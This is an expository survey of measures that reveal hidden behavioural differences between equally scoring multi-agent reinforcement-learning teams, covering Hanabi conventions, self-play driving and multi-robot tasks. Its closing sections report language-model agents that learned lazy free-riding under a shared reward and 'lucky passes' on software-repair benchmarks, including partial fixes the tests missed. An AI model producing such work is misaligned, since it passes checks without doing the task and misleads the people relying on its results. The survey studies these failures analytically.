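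SND is calculated directly from the policies' action distributions, so identical policies score exactly zero. When a measure is estimated from a sample of actions or answers, identical agents can score well above zero by chance. *Beyond Alignment* (2026), a study of cultural diversity among language-model agents, gave five agents the same model and the same national identity. Across nine models, their pairwise diversity scores ranged from 4.6 to 15.2, although the agents differed only by chance. Other studies could also test identical agents to estimate the score that chance alone produces.

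### Has an agent changed since the last checkpoint?

To follow one agent through training, Khlifi and colleagues compare its current policy $\pi_i$ with its earlier policy $\pi_i'$. They call $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_i')$ the *agent update divergence*. They also track *policy entropy*,

$$H(\pi_i)=-\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid o)\log\pi_i(a\mid o),$$

which is high when the agent spreads its choices evenly over actions and zero when it always picks the same one.

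Suppose an agent's probability of turning left goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The divergence between the two policies is 0.34, but entropy is 0.61 before and after, because it depends on how random the agent is, not which action it prefers. Update divergence can miss the same change if it happens gradually. In ten equal steps from 0.3 to 0.7, each step has a divergence of less than 0.004, and the total is about 0.034, a tenth of the 0.34 measured directly. Churn, by contrast, adds up to a large total with little lasting change. Comparing distant checkpoints directly avoids both problems.

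The third diagnostic, *task switching*, counts how often the agent takes each action during evaluation and converts the counts into proportions:

$$\mathcal{T}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{a}_i^t\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i^t$ has a 1 for the action taken at step $t$ and 0 for the rest. Unlike the other two diagnostics, this one records what the agent did, not only what its policy would allow. Taken literally, though, the formula greatly exaggerates differences between the counts, because softmax raises $e$ to the power of each one. An agent that turns left 60 times and right 40 times would get more than 0.999999 for left. Plain shares of 60% and 40% would be easier to read. Both versions ignore the order of actions and the situations in which the agent took them.

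Khlifi and colleagues used these diagnostics to explain a known gap in scores. In seven versions of the foraging game that Cardei and colleagues also used, MAA2C almost always outperformed MAPPO. In the version they examined, MAPPO's agents appeared to settle early on a poor policy and keep it for over a million steps, relying heavily on one movement action. MAA2C's agents kept changing and used a wider range of actions. The explanation is plausible, but the plots come from a single seed.

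In the warehouse environment, successful policies relied heavily on one action that the unsuccessful methods did not learn to exploit. Khlifi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the failures, which earlier researchers had attributed to infrequent rewards. Action counts alone cannot confirm this explanation, because neglecting a useful action could be either a cause or a result of failing to learn.

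### When two agents swap roles

Suppose two robot agents enter a warehouse whose left and right halves are equally busy. At training checkpoint A, agent 1 always steers left (−1) and agent 2 always steers right (+1). At checkpoint B, they have swapped directions.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Distance between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Checkpoint B | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Distance from A to B, for each agent | 2 | 2 | |

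The team delivers as much as before, and its SND is 2 at both checkpoints. Mean pairwise KL divergence would not change either. But each agent now does the opposite of what it did before, and its distance from its earlier policy is as large as the steering range allows. A measure of how agents differ from one another also misses any shift they all make together, such as both robots steering half a unit further to the right.

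Whether a swap matters depends on whether the agents are interchangeable. If the robots are identical, the owner may not care which one goes left. One way to tell a swap from a newly learned role is to compare checkpoints twice, first matching each agent with its former self and then with the former agent it most resembles. In the example, the average distance is 2 under the first matching and 0 under the second, so the agents have swapped roles without learning new ones.

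Agents may also swap behaviours within an episode. If agent 1 steers left for the first half and right for the second, while agent 2 does the reverse, both steer straight ahead on average, although they differ at every moment. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that SND can treat policies as identical even when the team is diverse throughout an episode. It proposes a related measure, Neural Manifold Diversity, which applies the same pairwise distance to the behaviours in use at a given time, regardless of which agents are using them. This measure can detect diversity that agents' swaps would otherwise hide within an episode, but it cannot detect a lasting exchange of roles between checkpoints because it ignores agents' identities.

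### What kinds of behaviour occur?

All the measures so far require an investigator to decide in advance what to compare. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a method, MOHBA, that looks for groups of similar episodes in recorded data. It needs only the states and actions, not rewards or access to the agents' networks.

MOHBA summarises each episode $\tau$ in two kinds of code, which are short lists of numbers. A joint code $z$ describes what the team did, and an individual code $z_i$ describes what agent $i$ did. Training chooses the codes to maximise

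$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log\pi_i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_i)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_i\mid z)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours individual codes from which a model can reconstruct each agent's actions. The second keeps those codes predictable from the joint code. The third keeps the distribution of joint codes close to a mixture of bell curves, which encourages them to form clusters. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second and third terms. Episodes with similar behaviour get similar codes.

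Omidshafiei and colleagues tested MOHBA on a game in which two agents each move to region A or region B. Both agents earn a point per time step if at least one of them is in A and neither is outside the two regions. Three of the four combinations, (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A), therefore earn the same reward. In data from 50 training runs, MOHBA found two clusters of behaviour for each agent and three main clusters of joint behaviour, which corresponded to these three combinations. The individual clusters alone would not have shown that (B,B) was missing.

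In one of these runs, the team repeatedly flipped between two joint clusters during training. The individual codes show that the first agent had settled on one region while the second kept changing its preference. The two clusters must therefore have been (A,A) and (A,B), the only two rewarded combinations in which the first agent makes the same choice. Both earned one point per step, so the second agent had almost no incentive to stay in either region, and its switches would barely have shown in a plot of the score.

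The most ambitious test used policies from another laboratory, OpenAI, which had released checkpoints from a hide-and-seek game between two hiders and two seekers, with human labels for the main strategy at each stage. Omidshafiei and colleagues took four checkpoints: running and chasing, building forts, using ramps to get into the forts, and defending against the ramps. They recorded 100 episodes from each and trained MOHBA on the mixed episodes without the labels. The resulting clusters matched the labels well, both for the team and for individual agents. Ramp defence came out slightly closer to fort building, where the hiders also keep the seekers out, than to ramp use, which comes between the two in training.

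This was a fairly easy test, because people had chosen these checkpoints for their distinctive strategies. It shows that MOHBA can recover large, known differences, but not that it would find a subtle one that nobody had noticed. In a simpler game, where three agents climb hills, episodes were ranked by how far apart the agents finished and split into five equal-sized groups. The joint code alone predicted an episode's group with 54% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance, so it captures a substantial part of the behaviour, but far from all of it. Someone also has to look at the episodes in each cluster and decide what they have in common, and following a whole training run requires storing many episodes.

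### Do the measures track what they claim to?

Two 2026 studies tested such measures on teams whose training differed in a known way. Pais (2026), in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, compared individual and shared rewards in a five-against-five StarCraft battle. Each unit was one of three types, chosen at random for every episode. All five agents ran the same policy, so SND would have been zero throughout. Pais instead measured the mean pairwise KL divergence with each agent responding to its own observation.

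Pais also examined the agents' internal representations, expecting that a shared reward might erase the distinction between roles. One measure was *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the agents' internal states vary. If $\bar\sigma_k$ is the share of direction $k$ in the total, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k\bar\sigma_k\log\bar\sigma_k\Big).$$

One direction gives a rank of 1, or 0.2 when divided by the five agents. Three equally strong directions give 3, or 0.6. As a second check, Pais trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the unit type from an agent's internal state. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

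| Agent sees its own unit type | Reward | Effective rank per agent | Probe accuracy | Mean pairwise KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Individual | 0.29 | 73% | 1.23 | 48% |
| Yes | Shared | 0.31 | 75% | 1.07 | 39% |
| No | Individual | 0.29 | 49% | 1.13 | 39% |
| No | Shared | 0.30 | 49% | 0.98 | 24% |

Changing the reward did not affect probe accuracy, but hiding the unit type cut it to 49% under both rewards. The clusters in the agents' internal states therefore reflected what the agents could see. A researcher who had looked only at the first row might have concluded that the individual reward created the roles. Pais concludes that the geometry follows observation. The probe results support this, but effective rank barely changed across the four conditions, even when the clusters merged, so it was not sensitive to reward or observation in this experiment.

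KL divergence was higher under individual rewards in both comparisons, by about 0.15. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only three seeds and the standard deviation between them was up to 0.20. The individually rewarded teams also won more often, so the difference may partly reflect skill. In a second environment with 48 agents, where both policies won 84% of their test games, the divergence was lower with individual rewards (3.83) than with shared ones (4.11).

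Rodriquez and Ghawaly (2026), in *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment*, had far more data, with 50 runs per condition. They evolved groups of three small spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses, to jointly control one body. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. In half the conditions, each network's fitness was the group's score. In the other half, it was the network's marginal contribution to that score, which should discourage copying. The group chose its actions either by combining the three outputs or by following the most confident network.

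In the pole task with combined outputs, the median score was 498.0 with shared credit and 496.9 with marginal credit, a gap of 0.2%, but the networks behaved differently. To measure the difference, Rodriquez and Ghawaly drew 1,000 observations pooled from every group and recorded each network's choice for each one. On average, two networks in the same group disagreed on 42% of these observations with shared credit and 52% with marginal credit.

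Their other measures did not always agree with this one. *Diversity via Determinants* is the determinant of a table of similarities between the networks, which is zero whenever two of them behave identically. When the most confident network chose the action in the pole task, marginal credit clearly raised disagreement but had no detectable effect on the determinant. These results are compatible. If two networks behave identically and the third always does the opposite, the average disagreement over the three pairs is two thirds, the highest possible with two actions, but the determinant is zero.

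The third measure compared the situations each network reached and the actions it took when it controlled the body alone. Only one of its six comparisons between marginal and shared credit was statistically significant. Rodriquez and Ghawaly give this measure less weight because the networks evolved to work as a group, and their solo behaviour largely shows how they fail.

Marginal credit slightly reduced the determinant in the valley task when the networks voted, probably because duplicates can affect a vote. When two of three networks agree, they can outvote the third, and removing either one can change the result. Unlike duplicates in the example of the two door guards, which contribute nothing, these duplicates have a positive marginal contribution, so selection can favour them.

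None of these measures shows that a difference is useful. In one pendulum group that followed its most confident member, two networks made 47% and 48% of the decisions, alternating in blocks as the pendulum swung. The third made 6%, all late in the swing when the joints were at large angles. That network might have been essential for finishing the swing, or the other two might have managed without it. Removing it and running the group again would test this.

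## When does a hidden difference affect later performance?

Teams with equal scores can perform very differently with new partners, in a changed environment, or among people. A hidden difference matters if one team loses something its score depended on, such as a partner who uses the same signals. Otherwise, the difference may never affect the score.

### How private conventions form in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The score is the number of cards the team plays successfully, up to 25, but it drops to zero after three mistakes.

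Because hints are limited, players gain by giving them extra meaning. If two players give colour hints only for playable cards, a "green" hint means both that the card is green and that it is safe to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the extra meaning a *convention* and the colour *grounded* information, because the colour is true whatever the players intended. Agents that learn through self-play can form conventions that ignore the grounded information, such as "a red hint means play your second card". An agent from another training run may take the same hint to mean something else.

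A smaller game in the same paper shows how this happens. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. In ten runs of self-play, every pair learned to use the light. But "on" meant dog in about half the runs and cat in the others, so when Alice from one run played with Bob from another, they earned 10 points about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points with any sensible partner.

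*Other-Play*, a training method from 2020, prevents some of these conventions by using the symmetries of a game. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play stops agents from giving red a meaning that green lacks. Other conventions can still form. Most Other-Play agents use number hints to mark playable cards, but the agent from one of the twelve runs in the original work used colour hints instead, and it was the worst partner for the others.

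Off-Belief Learning controls what agents may infer from one another's actions. Let $o$ be everything an agent has seen and done so far, and let $h$ be a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, that fits $o$. The agent values its position as

$$\sum_h P_0(h\mid o)\,G_1(h).$$

$P_0(h\mid o)$ is the probability of $h$ if everyone had followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ until now, and $G_1(h)$ is the return the team can expect after $h$ if everyone follows the new policy $\pi_1$ from here on. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a partner's choice of hint carries no information beyond the fact it states, so no private meaning can form. The agent still learns to give useful hints at this first level, because it expects its partners to act on facts. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its $\pi_0$, and so on. Conventions return as the levels increase, in an order that should be the same in every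 run.

With three players, the ranking of the methods depended on who was playing:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Other-Play scored about 3.5 points higher than level 1 in self-play, but 3 points lower when the three players came from different runs. Private conventions are therefore worth having for a team that always stays together.

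In the two-player results, Other-Play and level 4 scored almost the same in self-play (24.14 and 24.10, a gap of 0.2%). Level 4 did better in cross-play, where it scored 23.76 to Other-Play's 21.77, and with the bot that imitates people, where it scored 16.76 to Other-Play's 8.55.

Hu and colleagues also measured behaviour directly, by counting how often agents knew both the colour and the number of the cards they played. Level-1 agents knew both for more than 60% of the cards they played, a much higher share than for the other agents. The share fell at higher levels even as cross-play scores rose, so it can be used to identify agents that rely on grounded information, but not to rank them by how well they play with unfamiliar partners.

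### Coordination with strangers in 2026

Some methods have since almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in two-player Hanabi, but a policy that plays well with one kind of unfamiliar partner may not play well with another. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, from November 2026, tested policies with agents from other seeds, two bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular with human players.

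| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a large bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
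| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The two versions of IPPO had equal scores in self-play but differed by almost nine points in cross-play. Anyone using cross-play scores to choose a partner for people would pick the second version, but it did no better than the first with the bots trained on human games. Similarly, level 4 and the first Claude Fable 5.1 program scored nearly the same with those bots but differed by almost ten points with Will-Hanabi.

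Coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code, wrote the programs. Each agent had up to two hours to write a policy, test it in self-play and revise it, with instructions to make it work with independently written partners. The finished program plays without the language model. In Hanabi, these programs scored lower in self-play than trained networks. The network in the last row learned by self-play but was penalised for departing from a program's choices, and it did well with every partner.

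Coding agents also had the best cross-play results in Yokai and Overcooked V2. In one version of Yokai, IPPO, IPPO with extra randomness and GPT-6 Astra's programs all scored 7.5 in self-play, but 1.6, 4.1 and 7.3 respectively in cross-play. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, however, Claude Opus 5's programs still averaged only 120 with one another, compared with 209 with themselves. When the instructions asked only for a high self-play score, more capable models scored higher but also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

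### A gap that narrows twice

A team's surroundings can also change while its members stay the same. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) tested this with Dynamic Passage, a version of the task in which two linked robots of different sizes pass through two gaps in a wall. The study compared teams whose robots had separate policies with teams that shared one policy, using six seeds for each, and changed the gaps during training.

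For the first 100 training iterations, both gaps were wide enough for either robot. Both kinds of team solved the task, and the robots with separate policies behaved almost alike. At iteration 100, one gap became too narrow for the larger robot, and both kinds of team dropped to a success rate of about 50%. Over the next 600 iterations, the separate policies became more different as the larger robot learned to take the wider gap. The shared policy never learned this, since the robots still could not observe their own sizes.

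At iteration 700 the gap widened again, and both kinds of team returned to their original reward. Their rewards no longer differed, but System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between the agents' policies, was still high in the teams with separate policies. When the gap narrowed a second time, at iteration 900, those teams performed as before, while the shared-policy teams fell back to about 50%.

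The difference in SND between iterations 700 and 900 therefore predicted which kind of team would cope. But a shared policy has an SND of zero by definition, so in this comparison, knowing how the researchers built the teams was enough to make the same prediction. The score history was also enough, because the rewards had already separated during the first narrowing.

Comparing the separate-policy teams at two checkpoints is more informative. Just before iterations 100 and 900, they had the same design and about the same reward, but their SND was low at the first checkpoint and high at the second. The same narrowing of the gap halved their success after the first checkpoint but had no effect after the second. This is direct evidence that checkpoints with equal scores can differ in ways that affect later performance. It is less clear that SND is the right way to detect the difference, since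 anyone who knew that the teams had trained on narrow gaps by the second checkpoint would also have expected them to cope.

In a similar experiment from the earlier study that introduced SND, Bettini and colleagues trained two agents to fly north together, where one could shield the other from a headwind. The agents learned the shielding formation during a windy period, kept it through 200 calm iterations because it had almost no downside, and earned the maximum reward as soon as the wind returned. Their SND was lower during the second windy period than during the first, though they handled the wind better, so a higher SND did not mean a better-learned skill. The calm period was fairly short, and longer training could eventually erode a formation that doesn't affect the reward.

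A disturbance can also come after training. Bettini and colleagues returned to the robots that carry a rod with an off-centre load, a task in which shared and separate policies earn the same maximum reward. They froze the policies and added increasing amounts of random noise to the robots' observations, running 50 episodes at each level. The separate policies lost less reward, probably because robots with a shared policy infer their roles from their observations, and noise can lead them to infer the wrong ones. However, the statistical test compared episodes, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

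The same caution applies to a soccer experiment in the 2024 study. Two five-player teams, one with a shared policy and one with its SND held at 0.2, both scored in almost every match against the scripted opponent they had trained with. In 10,000 matches against each other, the diverse team won 50.6% and lost or drew the rest. That many matches leave little doubt about how these two teams compare. But Bettini and colleagues had picked the best team of each kind, and shared-policy teams typically had a lower training reward than diverse teams, about 0.75 compared with 1.

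### Driving among people

Self-play can produce private conventions on the road as well. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 test scenarios, one car approached a junction on the main road and another approached from a side road with a give-way line. Both cars ran the same policy, and they never collided. But the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenarios, and hiding the line changed who yielded in only one scenario. The cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that did not depend on the traffic rule. A human driver who expected the side-road car to wait might not cooperate in the same way.

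Sisask and colleagues also compared two network designs, Deep Sets and Transformer, on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's driving score is the share of a route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

| Routes | Driving score: Deep Sets, Transformer | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30, 29 | 56, 84 | 0.60, 0.41 |
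| LAV | 27, 17 | 52, 80 | 0.62, 0.34 |
| Longest6 | 18, 23 | 36, 67 | 0.62, 0.44 |

On the first set, the scores are within the variation between repeats, but the policies fail in different ways. Deep Sets more often gets stuck or leaves the road, while the Transformer gets further but has nearly twice as many red-light violations. These weaknesses affect the scores by different amounts on the other two sets, so Deep Sets is clearly ahead on one and the Transformer on the other. The red-light count also needs careful interpretation, because about 84% of 110 inspected Transformer violations occurred because the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA penalises but the training environment did not. In the rest, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the line.

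Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested two driving policies in recorded human traffic. One learned from self-play alone. The other also learned from self-play, but with a penalty for diverging from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. In each test, the policy controlled one car while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. An episode scored 1 if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

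| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collisions the policy caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The score treats a collision and leaving the road as equal failures, so a drop in one can offset a rise in the other. It also ignores how hard a car hits something. In a separate analysis of collisions the policy caused, 23% of those from self-play alone changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data, 2% did.

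Driving speed explains part of the difference. Training discounts later rewards, which encourages a policy to arrive as early as possible, and the score doesn't penalize rushing. Episodes averaged 38 time steps (about 4 seconds) under self-play alone and 64 (about 6 seconds) with human data.

*Realism* here measures how closely the cars' speeds, distances and positions on the road match the recordings. It rose as the collision rate fell in this experiment, but it was not a reliable guide to safety. A model trained mainly to imitate 52 days of human driving had the highest realism, 0.755, yet caused collisions in 1.6% of episodes. It scored only 0.654, partly because it often failed to reach its destination.

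*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) also found that more successful policies were not reliably more realistic. The study compared training on randomly chosen traffic scenarios with curricula that favour the most useful ones. The best curricula reached a 99% success rate a billion time steps sooner than random choice. At the end of training, realism was 0.689 for random choice and between 0.644 and 0.657 for four of the curricula. On a second measure, however, the curriculum policies stayed closer to the recorded paths, so which policies drive more like people depends on the measure. Across checkpoints, the study's own realism measures did not correlate with success, collisions or leaving the road. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers reaching the goal and avoiding accidents but not driving like a person.

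Recorded traffic only partly substitutes for people, because recorded drivers cannot react. Some drive into the back of the policy's car, so Cornelisse and colleagues separately count the collisions that the policy caused. Policies can also adapt too closely to recordings. Those trained directly among recorded drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of episodes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% when the other cars ran the same policy. None of these experiments tested how human drivers would respond to the cars, whereas the Overcooked studies paired agents with human partners.

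### When a difference is harmless or harmful

Many behavioural differences will never affect performance. Two Hanabi teams can use opposite conventions indefinitely if their players stay the same, and it doesn't matter which of two identical robots takes the left half of a warehouse. A difference can also disappear because it doesn't help with the task. When four robots had the same goal, a shared policy reached the same reward with less training.

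Diversity can also hurt a team. In the soccer experiments, two-player teams that could not kick did best with SND held at 0.2 and worse at 0.1 or 0.5. Five-player teams that could kick and had no limit on diversity became extremely diverse and never learned to play well. Bettini and colleagues also warn that highly specialised agents may be unable to swap roles, so losing one agent can disable the team.

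SND tends to be higher in exactly these fragile teams. If $n$ agents divide equally into $c$ roles, and agents in different roles are a distance $x$ apart while those in the same role behave identically, then

$$\mathrm{SND}=x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)} .$$

The rowing boat has four agents in two roles and $x=2$, so its SND is 1.33, and every role has a backup. If each agent had its own role, SND would rise to 2, but any single breakdown would leave a role empty. High SND was associated with coping when the gap narrowed, but it could equally be associated with failure when an agent breaks down. A behavioural measure can predict how a team will respond only to a particular kind of change.

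### Testing whether a measure predicts failure

An experiment needs many separate training runs to show that a behavioural measure predicts later failure better than the score does. Researchers should choose the measure and the disturbance in advance, record the score and the measure under the original conditions, and freeze the policies before introducing the disturbance. If training continues, the result will reflect both what a team could already do and how fast it learns.

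For run $k$, let $J_k$ be the score, $D_k$ the behavioural measure and $L_k$ the performance lost after the disturbance. The researchers would fit two predictions to some of the runs,

$$\hat L_k=a+bJ_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat L_k=a'+b'J_k+c'D_k ,$$

and compare their errors on the remaining runs. If all the scores are equal, the first formula predicts the same loss for every run, so any improvement must come from $D$. Suppose half the teams lose 0.5 and half lose nothing. The score alone can do no better than predict 0.25 for each team, with a typical error of 0.25. A useful measure would bring that error well down on runs that played no part in the fitting.

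All the runs should use the same training method and team design. Otherwise, $D$ may only indicate which method produced the policy, as SND did in the comparison of shared and separate policies. $D$ should also predict later performance better than simpler measures, such as the separate collision and off-road rates or the team's score in an earlier disturbance. The test with the off-centre load comes closest to this plan because it uses equal rewards, frozen policies and a gradually increasing disturbance. However, it compares two kinds of team and doesn't relate differences in SND between runs to the reward each run lost.

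Even a successful prediction would not show that the measured behaviour causes the resilience. Researchers could test this for SND by setting its level themselves. The method that held the soccer teams at a chosen SND gives every agent a shared policy plus an individual deviation, and rescales the deviations to reach the target. Researchers could train many teams at several SND levels, keep those whose scores fall within a preset margin, and then narrow the gap for some and disable an agent in others.

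## Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

Language-model agents can also reach nearly equal scores while working in very different ways. The closest match to the teams described so far is a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems together, one of which almost stopped contributing during training. Most of the other evidence concerns agents that work alone, and much of it compares different models rather than two checkpoints of the same model.

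### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

A training method called ReMA divides each problem between a planner, which decides what to do next, and a reasoner, which carries out the steps. They take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. Both are the same language model with different instructions, and both get the same reward, which depends only on the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that this training tends to produce lazy reasoners, which return blanks or copy what the planner wrote.

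One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner ended the conversation, and the reasoner submitted 2,520.

A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Zhang and colleagues measured a turn's influence by blocking attention to everything in that turn and comparing the model's probabilities for the next turn with and without the block. They defined influence as the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Blocking a blank turn changes almost nothing, so its influence is close to zero.

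| Planner and reasoner | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Reasoner's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | Substantial |
| After ReMA | 74.4 | Far below the planner's |
| After ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but still below its untrained level |
| After a repaired form of training | 78.4 | Rises during training |

After ReMA's training, the system solved three fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500. Its score fell by 0.8%, so the systems before and after training are an equal-score pair at a margin of 1%. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, however, ReMA raised the average from 50.2 to 52.0. A single agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 55.1, so the lazy reasoner wasn't a sign of efficient specialisation.

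Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a reasoner that introduces an error may affect the next turn a great deal, while one that checks the planner's work and agrees with it may have hardly any effect.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

ReMA uses a version of GRPO, the method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. To stop long conversations from dominating, it divides each attempt's update by the number of turns $T$. Turn $t$ then contributes

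$$g_t=\frac{1}{T}Z_t ,$$

where $Z_t$ is the update that the turn would otherwise produce. Zhang and colleagues consider a short and a long attempt that share a beginning and earn the same final reward. They prove that the short attempt gets the larger update at turn $t$ unless $Z_t$ is larger in the long attempt by at least the ratio of the two lengths. Lazy attempts had fewer turns in the first 20 training steps, so the researchers conclude that the division favours laziness.

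But the inequality concerns only the size of an update, not its direction. Suppose one attempt has two turns, another has six, and $Z_t$ has size 1 in both. The updates have sizes 1/2 and 1/6, so training reinforces each turn of the shorter attempt three times as strongly if both attempts are right, and discourages it three times as strongly if both are wrong. The paper claims that training penalises the shorter attempt less when both attempts are wrong, which contradicts its own inequality.

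The two effects can cancel. Let $p$ be the share of right answers in the whole group and $q$ the share among lazy attempts. Before GRPO rescales them, right answers have an advantage of $1-p$ and wrong ones $-p$, so the average advantage of a lazy attempt is

$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p=q-p .$$

If lazy attempts are right as often as the rest, this is zero and stays zero when divided by a smaller $T$. The division makes the agent learn laziness faster only when lazy attempts are right more often than average. That may have been true early in training, but the lower number of turns doesn't prove it.

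An experiment gives more convincing evidence that the division does some harm. When the researchers put it back into their repaired system, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they tried, for example from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench. Accuracy alone cannot show that the division does this harm by making the reasoner lazy.

The repair drops the division and adds a reward for influence, averaged over similar turns in other attempts so that one odd phrasing doesn't determine the reward. (The printed formula gives influential turns a negative value, presumably because the subtraction is in the wrong order, since the reasoner's influence rose.) The repaired system also learns to discard its earlier work and start again, initially from examples prepared with another model, GPT-4o, so we can't attribute the whole gain from 74.4 to 78.4 to the reasoner's greater activity.

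### What carries over to an agent working alone

ReMA's reasoner became lazy through training on a shared reward, which makes it a direct counterpart to the teams in earlier sections. The free riders in *OpenSocialJax* differ because their weights stayed fixed. An agent working alone has no partner to do its work or swap roles with, so any comparison with free-riding or role exchange is only an analogy.

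A language-model agent's pass rate is also an average return, in which a passed task earns 1 and a failed task earns 0. During training, too, a careful pass and a clumsy one earn the same reward. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix a software bug and four pass, one after ten careful steps and another after fifty guesses. GRPO gives all four passing attempts the same advantage. This resembles profile aliasing, except that the quality of the work was never part of the reward.

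### Lucky passes in software repair

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes if its final change satisfies the project's tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,815 attempts by eight models at 47 of these bugs. All the models used the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history. Of the 1,136 attempts that passed, the study rated 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122 (10.7%) as "lucky passes", which reached a working fix through a poor process.

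The rating begins with rules that label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. On a sample of 200 steps, 192 of which had a consensus label among seven annotators, the rules matched the consensus 93.8% of the time. For each bug, the researchers then merged successful attempts into a branching map of known solutions, always leaving out the attempt they were about to score. The rating is

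$$q=0.25\,C+0.25\,H+0.18\,S+0.12\,W+0.10\,A+0.10\,O ,$$

with every term on a scale from 0 to 100:

- $C$ is the share of the best-matching known solution that the attempt covers.
- $H$ is coherence. It is the share of changes between stages that move the work forward, reduced for blind retries.
- $S$ is the share of the known solution's stages that the attempt reaches.
- $W$ compares the order of the stages.
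- $A$ compares the individual steps and their order.
- $O$ is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A passing attempt is ideal at 70 or above and lucky below 47.

Four of the terms, worth 65 of the 100 points, measure resemblance to other solutions. An unusual but sensible attempt can therefore score poorly, and Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid alternatives. Without those 15, the lucky rate is 9.4%. The cutoff of 47 is also hard to justify, because they chose it to separate passes from failures on a different formula, then applied it to this one. When they rebuilt the maps from other successful attempts, the lucky rate was 8.3%.

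| Kind of lucky pass | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Quick fix that the agent never checked | 19 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

A partial fix makes the score wrong, because part of the bug remains. Long exploration may still end in a good fix, but it uses more steps and tokens than necessary. In one attempt at a Django bug, GPT-4.1 had made the one-line fix and run the tests successfully by step 43, then spent 57 more steps rereading directories. The whole attempt used 2.6 million tokens.

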